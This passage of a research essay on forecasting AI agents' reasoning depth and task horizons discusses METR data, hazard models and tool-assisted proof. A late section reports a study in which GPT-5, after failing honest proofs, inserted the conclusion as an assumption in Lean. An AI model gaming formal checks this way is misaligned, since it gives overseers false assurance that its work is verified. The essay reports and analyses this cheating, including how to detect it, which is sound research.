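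The eight misses in the same direction aren't independent, because they are all measured from one fitted line. If its slope is slightly too low, every later model will tend to land above it. We therefore can't rule out bad luck by comparing the misses to eight coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 256 chance. The test does show that the old trend was biased low for this period, but not that the next trend will be. Raising every forecast by 3.6 times now would assume another acceleration.

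A back-test should also be repeated from several cutoff dates, as Epoch AI does, because a single cutoff may fall just before a jump. It should include a simple baseline, such as "no improvement on the current best model". A complicated curve shouldn't be used as the forecast if it predicts later models no better than a straight line does.

### What a new training method does to the curve

A new training method can raise capability once, change the rate of improvement, or both. Fitting a single line treats all these changes as steady growth. Suppose execution length normally doubles every year, but a new method also multiplies it by eight between the second and third of five annual models. The models reach 1, 2, 32, 64 and 128 steps. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these lengths gives a doubling time of about six months. It predicts around 10,000 steps three years after the last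 model, but yearly doubling would give only 1,024.

A line fitted only to the first two models would err in the other direction. It would have the right growth rate, but its predictions for later models would be too low by a factor of eight.

Reasoning training seems to have caused a jump of this sort, and its size varied widely by task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed very roughly ten times as much computing power in pre-training to match the reasoning models that followed it on three mathematics and science benchmarks. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were slight on creative writing and on guessing where a photograph was taken. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a jump measured on one benchmark will be the same size on another. The estimates are rough, partly because the newer models also spent longer on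 each answer, which contributed to the gains alongside the training.

A temporary acceleration is harder to handle than a single jump. When a method is new, developers can quickly increase the computing power they use for it because they start from very little. Once it takes up a large share of their computing budget, this growth slows. A curve fitted to the period of rapid growth would then be too steep for later models, even though it matches every model so far.

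*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a combined capability score to October 2028 and calls its own forecast naive. Every model that advanced the frontier after the paper's October 2024 cutoff was a reasoning model, so any extrapolation to them from older models had to span a change in method. An extrapolation to 2028 may well have to span another.

### How far ahead a short series can go

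Even if the curve is right, the forecast gets less certain with distance. With n models at dates tᵢ, average date t̄ and scatter σ around the line, the standard error of a straight line at date t is

σ √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

If the models are evenly spaced, this error is about 1.8 times as large half a series-length beyond the last model as it is at the last model, and about 2.6 times as large a full series-length beyond. Uncertainty about the curve comes on top. These rules of thumb follow from that and from the record so far:

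1. Start the series after the last known break, and don't extrapolate from fewer than five models.
2. Look ahead no more than half the time the series covers, or the longest period over which a back-test has worked, whichever is shorter.
3. Extrapolate every curve that survived the back-test, and stop where they disagree by more than the decision can tolerate.
4. Make the range at least as wide as the errors in the back-test, in both directions.
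5. Check that the predicted task would fit in the model's context and output limit.

The running-sum results fail the first rule because only three of the five models set a record. Even if they passed, seven months of data would justify forecasting only three or four months ahead.

METR's series does better. It covers the 19 months from o1-preview in September 2024 to the last models in April 2026, which allows a forecast to about the start of 2027. Malo and colleagues' faster fit reaches a 40-hour task horizon in December 2026, just inside that limit, but reaches a working month well after it. Applying their back-test error, a factor of 3.6, in both directions gives a range of 11 to 144 hours around the 40-hour forecast, or about a day and a half of work to most of a working month.

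## Converting reasoning depth into the length of real tasks

Converting a forecast of reliable depth into a length of unattended work requires a measure of task length, an estimate of how many reasoning steps an hour of work contains, and an account of what happens when a step goes wrong. METR's task horizon is the best available measure of task length.

### How METR calculates a task horizon

METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and estimates the rest, runs an AI agent on each task several times, and fits a curve to the agent's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

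P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because their results partly overlap.

The 50% task horizon is simply h. For any other success rate s, the horizon is

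h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper on human oversight of AI agents, cite METR horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those two numbers imply a β of about 1.4. The curve then predicts 99% success on a two-minute task and 12% on a four-hour one.

METR (2026) describes a task horizon as an amount of serial human labour, specifically a newcomer's. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

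The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* complains that the dataset lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Some length ranges also contain few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025.

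### The series and its doubling times

These are some of METR's 50% horizons, in minutes, on its original suite and on the one it enlarged in January 2026:

| Model | Released | Original suite | Enlarged suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 (58–170) |
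| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. The doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year, as METR reported in January:

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
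| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Two people may therefore cite METR correctly and give different doubling times for task horizons, one seven months and the other three.

In March 2026 METR removed a term from the fit that had mistakenly penalised steep curves, making every model's curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It should also make the doubling times above slightly longer, because the penalty had tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak models.

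The choice of tasks matters more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did especially well. METR says Anthropic reported not training on them, and suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

### A worked conversion

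Suppose a model makes an error on a fraction e of its reasoning steps, and each hour of human work contains d steps that the result depends on. A fraction f of errors would ruin the result if left unfixed, and the agent repairs a fraction r of those in time. On average, the agent then leaves d × e × f × (1 − r) fatal errors unrepaired per hour of human work.

A puzzle with no second chances has an error rate of just e per step. Let L be the number of steps the model can complete on such a puzzle at some success rate. If errors are rare and their rate is constant, the task horizon T at the same success rate is

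T = L / (d × f × (1 − r))

For example, GPT-5.5's 50% reliable depth on ProLong, the set of Prolog puzzles, is between 16 and 20. Judging by the length of the programs, a typical proof at depth 18 has about 1,000 inferences, and the model has to get all of them right, so L is about 1,000.

The other three numbers are assumptions. Let an hour of work contain 200 such steps, or one every 18 seconds, let half of all errors be fatal, and let the agent repair half of the fatal ones. The horizon is then 1,000 / (200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20 hours. This is how far it moves when the assumptions change:

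| Change | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 20 hours |
| 50 steps per hour | 80 hours |
| 1,000 steps per hour | 4 hours |
| 10% of errors fatal | 100 hours |
| All errors fatal | 10 hours |
| 90% of fatal errors repaired | 100 hours |
| No repair | 10 hours |
| Least favourable value of all three | 1 hour |
| Most favourable value of all three | 2,000 hours |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about four years of progress. None of the values seems absurd, but the studies discussed here didn't measure them on METR's tasks.

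A careless choice of L causes an even larger error. A forecaster who put the depth of 18 into the formula but still counted all 200 steps in each hour would get 22 minutes instead of 20 hours.

The repair rate is the hardest of the three to estimate. Reasoning models already catch some of their own mistakes while solving a puzzle, and L includes that benefit, so r should cover only the additional repairs that real work makes possible, such as when a program crashes and the agent reads the error message. Changes in r also have the largest effect when r is already high. Raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the task horizon without any change in reasoning.

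Li and colleagues avoid some of this by using a larger unit, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries, so that the agent's own repairs count as part of the unit. If a cycle corresponds to five minutes of human work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 55-minute horizon is 11 cycles, and the success rate per cycle is 0.5^(1/11), or about 94%. With one-minute cycles it would be nearly 99%. This is a sensible way to describe an agent, but the success rate is calculated from the task horizon, so it can't be used to predict that horizon from performance on a puzzle.

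The conversion may still work for growth rates. If d, f and r stay the same from one model to the next, they cancel out, and the task horizon doubles whenever L does. ProLong's problems double in size about every 2.6 levels of depth. So if better step-by-step accuracy alone explained METR's 131-day doubling time, reliable depth on ProLong would have to rise by about seven levels a year. Running ProLong on a few older models could test this prediction.

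### Models measured on both scales

The more direct test is to check whether measured depth and task horizon correlate across models that have both. This is currently impossible for the models tested on ProLong. METR lists the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among those without a task horizon, and none of the other six appears in METR's record of updates.

The running-sum test, in which a model adds up a long list of numbers, offers three models. METR measured all of them on its original suite:

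| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | METR 50% horizon (minutes) | Additions per minute of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 75 | 5.8 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 109 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 138 | 15.8 |

The last column varies by a factor of 4.5, so the conversion rate is not constant. A forecaster who calibrated the rate on Grok 4 would have predicted a horizon of about 10 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2.3 hours, and the prediction falls outside the 95% interval for that measurement on either suite. Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 also rank in opposite order on the two tests.

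The correlation between the logarithms is 0.76, but with only three models it would have to exceed 0.997 to reach the usual 5% significance level. METR has also measured DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but the running-sum results for those models are only bounds. Redwood Research's questions about linked facts add Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did better on both scales, but two points can show only that the scales rank the models in the same order.

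About 14 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7. Even then, release date would be a problem, because nearly everything about language models has improved since 2023 and almost any two scores will correlate across generations. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids most of this problem, but the only close pair is Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their list lengths differ sixfold, and their horizons differ by about a quarter.

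### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The conversion also assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. Ord (2025) proposed a constant hazard as an explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The rationale, given in Forethought's web version of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is the same model as multiplying p by itself for every step of a proof.

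Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve. His starting point was an old puzzle in biology. Large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small ones, and they probably don't because they have evolved better error correction. He wondered whether AI agents might show something similar on long tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. A k below 1 means the hazard falls as a task goes on, and a k above 1 means it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model.

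That persuaded Ord to withdraw his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The models' values of k cluster around 0.6, with little change over the years, while the human value is about 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed at about 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%, but at only 84% of six-minute tasks instead of 93%.

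This reading has a serious problem, because the measured hazard can decline even if it doesn't decline on any individual task. Suppose tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds, each with a constant hazard. The agent has a half-life of four hours on the easy kind and 15 minutes on the hard kind, so its average success rate is 45% at one hour and 25% at four. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four. The overall hazard seems to fall because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by four hours, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

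Zhao (2026) proved this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any METR-style curve with β of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If tasks differ in difficulty by a multiplying factor, the same curve is also compatible with any within-task k of at least β, including values well above 1. The same applies to Hamilton's Weibull curves, so a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the true within-task value is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53.

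This part of the argument is convincing. The proofs are short and follow from known results in survival analysis, and Ord had mentioned the possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's curve doesn't contain the information needed to show that hazards decline within a task.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each task several times, and Zhao uses the agreement between runs to recover some of the missing information. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, since the agent faces two hours of risk either way. The curve for double successes should therefore be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. In general the shift is 1/k doublings, so a shift of less than one doubling means the hazard is rising, and more than one means it is falling.

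Runs of the same task agree so often that most estimated shifts are well below one. GPT-5's shift was 0.30 on the original suite (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), using only pairs of runs from different batches. The five strongest models on that suite all had intervals entirely below one. A declining hazard would produce an interval entirely above one, and no model on either suite had one. Zhao reports a similar result from Merlet Echavarría's separate analysis, in which requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard predicts a factor of 4.

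The evidence from the enlarged suite is less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one when Zhao used all pairs of runs. When Zhao used only pairs from different batches, three of the five models that could be tested had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did.

The test also needs several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

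- Once the task is fixed, one run's success doesn't affect another's.
- Difficulty varies by the same amount among short tasks and long ones.
- The average success curve has the shape METR assumes.
- METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude didn't depend on the results.
- A long task is like a short task that carries on for longer.

The last is the hardest to accept. A four-hour task may be a different kind of problem from a one-hour task. If so, a small shift might only mean that difficulty for the AI grows faster than human time. Zhao acknowledges that the data fit both explanations. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. The paper gives good reason to drop the claim that hazards have been shown to decline, but it is much weaker evidence that they rise.

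An experiment could settle the question by cutting one task off at several lengths and running each version many times. The running-sum test comes close, and its results suggest that the answer may differ between models that respond directly and those trained to reason at length.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

Every version of the argument treats each minute of human time as an equal exposure to risk. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI stays flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, which counts against this assumption. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes it does throughout. On held-out tasks, Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted success better than the linear version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly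 the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the two methods gave almost the same curves.

This finding is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of dependent steps per human hour. If a 30-minute task contained 15 times as many steps as a 2-minute task, it should be much harder for an agent that errs at a constant rate. Perhaps many of the longer tasks in that range take people longer because they involve typing or looking things up. The finding matters less for current forecasts, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line may not stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, about 30 hours, and another flat stretch there would make horizons rise quickly without much gain in ability.

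Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with a study of a broad range of economic tasks, where human time poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

Mathematics provides a second test. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical puzzles with short programs. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, and fitted both Ord's exponential curve and METR's logistic curve.

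The exponential fitted fairly well for a curve with one adjustable number. When the problems were sorted into six groups by human time, it explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups across 22 systems. It explained 99% for GPT-5.4 but only 47% for GPT-5.1, and the researchers have no good explanation for the difference. The exponential and logistic curves gave similar horizons. For GPT-5.4, the exponential half-life was 4.07 hours and the logistic 50% horizon was 4.28 hours.

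This doesn't show that the exponential is right. Six points are too few to distinguish it from similar curves, and changing the number of groups from five to eight moved GPT-5.4's half-life from 3.8 to 5.0 hours. Holmes and Schmitt also dropped groups in which a system solved nothing, which removes some of the evidence about how fast success falls on hard problems. And they point out that these puzzles usually depend on finding one good idea, after which little work remains, so the puzzles are a poor test of a theory about long chains of steps.

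### Why the curve matters at 99% and hardly at 50%

Agents fail and succeed about equally often near the 50% horizon, so the data there pin down any reasonable curve. At 99% the data are sparse, and the result depends on the curve's shape. Consider three curves for a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50%. The Weibull curve uses Hamilton's typical k of 0.6, and the logistic curve has the slope that gives the same 80% horizon:

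| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12 hours | 3 h 52 min | 10 minutes |
| Logistic | 12 hours | 1 h 49 min | 82 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 12 hours | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |

The first and last rows agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Curves fitted to METR's data can differ even more. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The logistic fits slightly better, but he finds the Weibull more plausible in advance and concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 20 equals about 19 months of progress. By comparison, when METR tried a range of alternative curves on Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, which equals two and a half months.

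If every model's curve had the same shape, the doubling time would be the same at every success rate. METR expects something like this, but the fitted curves have been getting shallower. In Zhao's refit, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as Claude Opus 4's. Calculated from the fitted slopes, its 80% horizon is only 3.3 times as long, and its 99% horizon is shorter, 20 seconds instead of 31.

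Strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve has to become shallow to fit those failures, so a shallower curve doesn't show that agents have become less reliable on short work. METR demonstrated the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A 99% horizon read from a shallow curve mostly reflects a few odd failures on short tasks.

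A high success rate can also mean two things. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the average over all tasks of that length. The two resulting horizons are similar at 50% but differ by about a factor of ten at 80%, because some tasks are nearly hopeless. GPT-5, for example, always fails about a third of tasks of around two hours, so its average on them can't reach 80%. A statistician who does some work with METR agreed with Moss that the average is the right quantity. For a forecaster, the choice depends on how the agent is used. Someone who gives an agent whatever comes up needs the average, but someone who has learned which tasks it can do may get much better results.

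### Whether to use the conversion

The main argument for converting depth into hours is that long tasks contain chains of dependent steps, so an agent that errs less often on each step should get further. METR also deliberately measures serial work, and a curve derived from this step-by-step account fits the Project Euler results reasonably well. The conversion needs only a stable relationship between depth and hours to be useful for trends, and the three rates could be stable over a model generation or two even if nobody knows their values.

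The case against converting depth into task length is stronger at present. The three rates allow almost any answer, and the repair rate seems likely to change as developers train agents to test their own work. On the only depth-like test with more than two models to compare, the conversion rate varied by a factor of 4.5. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on METR's suite but about 34 minutes on the Project Euler problems, partly because only the fastest human solvers were timed on those problems. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, leaves open whether any general theory predicts reliability on long tasks.

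The software around a model can also change its horizon. Holmes and Schmitt found that inside an agent built for these problems, GPT-5's horizon rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. These weren't controlled comparisons, but gains of that size would take several months at the usual rate of progress that METR reports.

A forecaster who wants an estimate in hours should extrapolate task horizons directly, at a 50% or perhaps 80% success rate, rather than derive them from depth. Depth is more useful for explaining why task horizons changed. If they jump while depth on a fixed test stays flat, better error repair or better software is a likely cause, and the forecaster can ask how much further those can improve.

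## Adjusting for code execution, solvers and proof checkers

Depth tests usually forbid tools, but an agent doing real work can write a program or call a solver whenever a deduction gets long. This removes the limit on the depth of that deduction but creates a new limit, because the model first has to state the problem in a form the program or solver can use. If that takes hundreds of formal rules, the model will probably get some of them wrong.

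### Translate, deduce, read back

Offloading has three stages. In Alice's case, the model translates the access policy into Prolog, the interpreter looks for a proof, and the model reports the result in English.

Each stage can go wrong. The model might leave the word "verified" out of the third rule, so that the interpreter approves people who never passed a background check. A solver might run out of time. Prolog returns "false" whenever it finds no proof. A model could misreport this as the policy forbidding access, when the policy may not cover the case.

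The chance of a right answer is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(right answer) ≈ P(translation is right) × P(solver finishes) × P(model reads the result correctly)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. The product is approximate because a bad translation can still give the right answer by luck, especially on a yes-or-no question.

Suppose a policy has 200 rules and the model translates each one correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The whole translation is correct with probability 0.999^200, or 82%. If the solver finishes 99% of the time and the model reads the result correctly 99% of the time, the overall success rate is 80%. Nearly all the failures come from translation, and the calculation doesn't depend on the depth of the proof.

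Depth still matters indirectly, because deep problems tend to be long. ProLong's problems are already in Prolog and need no translation, but their sizes show what would happen if they were in English:

| Depth | Rules and facts | Chance of a flawless translation at 99.9% each | At 99.99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 363 | 70% | 96% |
| 12 | 747 | 47% | 93% |
| 16 | 2,454 | 9% | 78% |
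| 22 | 8,806 | 0.01% | 41% |

At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a flawless translation falls below one half just before depth 12. GPT-5.5's 50% reliable depth is between 16 and 20 when it works through the ready-made Prolog. Cutting translation errors tenfold would move the 50% point for translation to just beyond depth 20. The table somewhat understates the reliability of translation, since facts are easier to translate than rules and often come from a database. The figures also depend on every statement mattering, which is true of ProLong but not of most documents.

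Length is an easier limit to deal with than depth. Translating rule 150 doesn't require the result of rule 149, so a model can translate the rules in any order and recheck them one at a time. The main exception is names, which have to match across all the rules. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver will treat "like" in one formula and "likes" in another as two unrelated predicates. The paper also lists missing brackets and invented premises as errors. A missing bracket will usually stop the solver, which alerts the model, but an invented premise won't.

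### What programs do well

On ProLong, the deduction itself is trivial for a program. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that the SWI-Prolog interpreter's median time on provable queries rose only from 0.03 seconds at depth 0 to 0.42 seconds at depth 22.

The comparison with the language models makes the interpreter look better than it should, because the problems are written in its own language and never require it to backtrack, and the researchers used it to confirm the answer key. No model seems to have used the interpreter as a tool, so the result doesn't show how well a model and an interpreter would do together.

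Solvers can struggle with other kinds of problem. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compared several formats for a model's translation. Higher-level formats reduced the errors models make when they encode a problem by hand. But they could cause more trouble when the system later ran the code and converted it into symbolic form, and the conversion could become a computational bottleneck. A format that raises the first factor in the formula may therefore lower the second.

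A short program can also replace a very long procedure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models' accuracy on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi collapses beyond a certain puzzle size. Moving 15 disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, which would fill about 328,000 tokens at 10 tokens per move. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked models for a function, written in Lua, that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens.

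Lawsen calls the test preliminary, gives no accuracy figures or number of trials, and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistically strong result. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and an earlier version contained errors that Lawsen has since corrected. The result is still easy to believe, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise that takes only a few lines.

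For the same reason, the test proves little about other tasks. A model may have memorized the program, which is fine for someone who needs the 32,767 moves. But the test doesn't show that a model could find an equally short program for an unfamiliar task of that length, and many tasks have no short program.

A program can also help by checking a model's work. Srivastava and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to solve the seven-disk puzzle. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd was illegal. It continued and wrote at line 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the solution takes 127 moves. A simple simulator would have rejected the 23rd move, and the model could then have tried another.

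### What translation has cost in practice

In program-aided prompting, which dates from 2022, a model writes a short program whose output becomes the answer. Several systems from 2023 applied the idea to logic. SatLM had the model write constraints for a solver, Logic-LM sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could make repairs, and LINC took a vote among several translations.

Their results depended heavily on the text. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, compare methods on ProofWriter, which uses plain, regular sentences, and on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. These are the accuracies with GPT-4:

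| Method | ProofWriter | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no solver | 68.1% | 35.1% |
| Logic-LM | 79.0% | 19.6% |
| LINC (their imitation of it for AR-LSAT) | 98.3% | 37.8% |
| Draft-and-Prune | 98.3% | 78.4% |

Logic-LM did better than written reasoning in one test and much worse in the other. Only 32.6% of its AR-LSAT programs ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, so 19.6% of all the programs ran and were correct. These two rates don't match the formula's factors exactly, because a program can fail to run due to either bad syntax or a slow solver. But they separate programs that failed to run, which the system can detect, from programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, which it can't.

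Draft-and-Prune, Ni and colleagues' method, has the model draft several plans in English and write a program for each. It discards any program that allows no possible answer or more than one, then takes a vote among the rest. With 20 attempts per question, 91.7% of questions had at least one surviving program, and the method answered 85.5% of those correctly.

Most of the improvement came from discarding programs. Without that step, accuracy was only 45.1%. But the step relies on knowing that exactly one answer is right, which a multiple-choice test guarantees. A contract or company policy may contradict itself or leave a question open, so much of the gain may not carry over to real work.

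Even the programs that ran and produced a single answer were wrong on about one question in seven. A few of these cases may be errors in the test, since Ni and colleagues found problems with its answer key. In the others, the program misstated the question. According to *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), standard parsers and theorem provers can't automatically detect errors of this kind, such as writing "some" for "all".

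Errors that a parser can detect are now rare in the better models. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* reports an average of 7.3 errors per type of syntax error for mistral-nemo, compared with 0.5 for gemma4-31b. Errors of meaning are harder to count. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide translation errors into 28 categories and criticize existing evaluations for giving only a verdict or a score, without showing where a translation went wrong. A forecaster will therefore have trouble finding the error rate per rule that the worked example needs.

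Offloading is responsible for only some translation errors. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two experts examined 100 formal statements written by models. The paper separates cases where the model misunderstood the original wording from cases where it understood the wording but chose the wrong formal expression. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably get the answer wrong with or without a solver.

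The benefit of a solver also shrinks as models improve, at least on short problems. On AR-LSAT, Draft-and-Prune with ten attempts raised GLM-4-plus from 49.1% to 80.0% and DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with written reasoning alone and 95.4% with the solver. Because Kimi-K2.5 can almost solve this test unaided, its scores can't show how much a solver would help on a problem with thousands of rules. Two other recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, still did substantially better with Draft-and-Prune than with the same number of written attempts.

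### Proof checkers

A model using a proof checker such as Lean, unlike one using a solver, writes the proof itself. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. A deep proof is still hard to find, but Lean returns an error message for a wrong step, and the model can try again. Because Lean exposes every deductive error, the repair rate for these errors in the earlier conversion from depth to hours depends only on whether the model can find a valid step instead.

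However, Lean can't check whether the assumptions and theorem match the original English. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this gap. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked them to write the assumptions, theorem and proof in Lean.

When a model wrote everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. Lean successfully compiled between 87% and 99% of the outputs. When the models could choose an answer, their "true" and "false" verdicts were right 94% to 98% of the time. If they couldn't find a proof, they usually reported that, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and suggested that a literal translation might not be enough.

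Splitting the job into two stages made things worse. The model first wrote the assumptions and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added new assumptions in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases the researchers classified, the added assumption was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after the model had tried and failed to prove the theorem honestly. The two-stage design may have encouraged it, since the model couldn't go back and correct a bad translation.

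DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the assumptions in the second stage, because its errors came earlier, in the translation. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem leaves out a fact the proof needs, that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, then added the conclusion as an assumption, although it reported the answer as uncertain.

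A simple program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the assumptions before and after the proof. It can't catch DeepSeek-R1's error, which the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed. To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare the formal assumptions with the original text. This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, which is the main practical benefit of a proof checker, but it still takes longer as the specification grows.

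A high compilation rate is weak evidence that a system often answers the intended question. In the two-stage version, GPT-5's final output compiled for about 82% of the problems in the larger test set, but its "true" and "false" verdicts on that set were right only about 70% of the time.

### Gains from working with tools

A forecaster would ideally compare the same models on the same tasks with and without tools. The Project Euler results from Holmes and Schmitt look like such a comparison, but they aren't. Their base models could already run code, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The agents added other things, such as splitting a problem into parts, retrying, and submitting several answers and learning whether each was right. These are the 50% horizons:

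| Model | Base model | With agent software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 hours | 1.44 hours |
| Grok 4 | 0.33 hours | 0.70 hours |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.32 hours | 0.37, 0.81, 0.92 or 1.73 hours, depending on the agent |

The last row shows that the gain depends heavily on the agent's design. One design barely improved Grok 4 Fast, while another made its horizon more than five times as long. The largest figure comes from only 19 problems and has a 90% interval from 0.82 to over 100 hours, so the true gain could be much smaller. The agents also attempted fewer problems than the base models.

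A model probably benefits a lot from being told whether its answer is right, because it can then guess again. Software developers get similar feedback from automated tests, but someone writing a strategy or a legal opinion usually doesn't. The Project Euler gains are therefore better evidence about work that is checked automatically than about unattended work in general.

Research on state-space models suggests that how a model uses its tools matters. These models have a fixed-size memory, whereas the memory of a transformer, the usual type of language model, grows with the text it reads. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Infinity and Beyond* that a fixed-memory model can't solve tasks in which the number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem. Such a model can be in only a limited number of states when it begins its answer, so it can produce only a limited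 range of answers, however long it reasons first. A single tool call doesn't help, because the result has to pass through the same memory.

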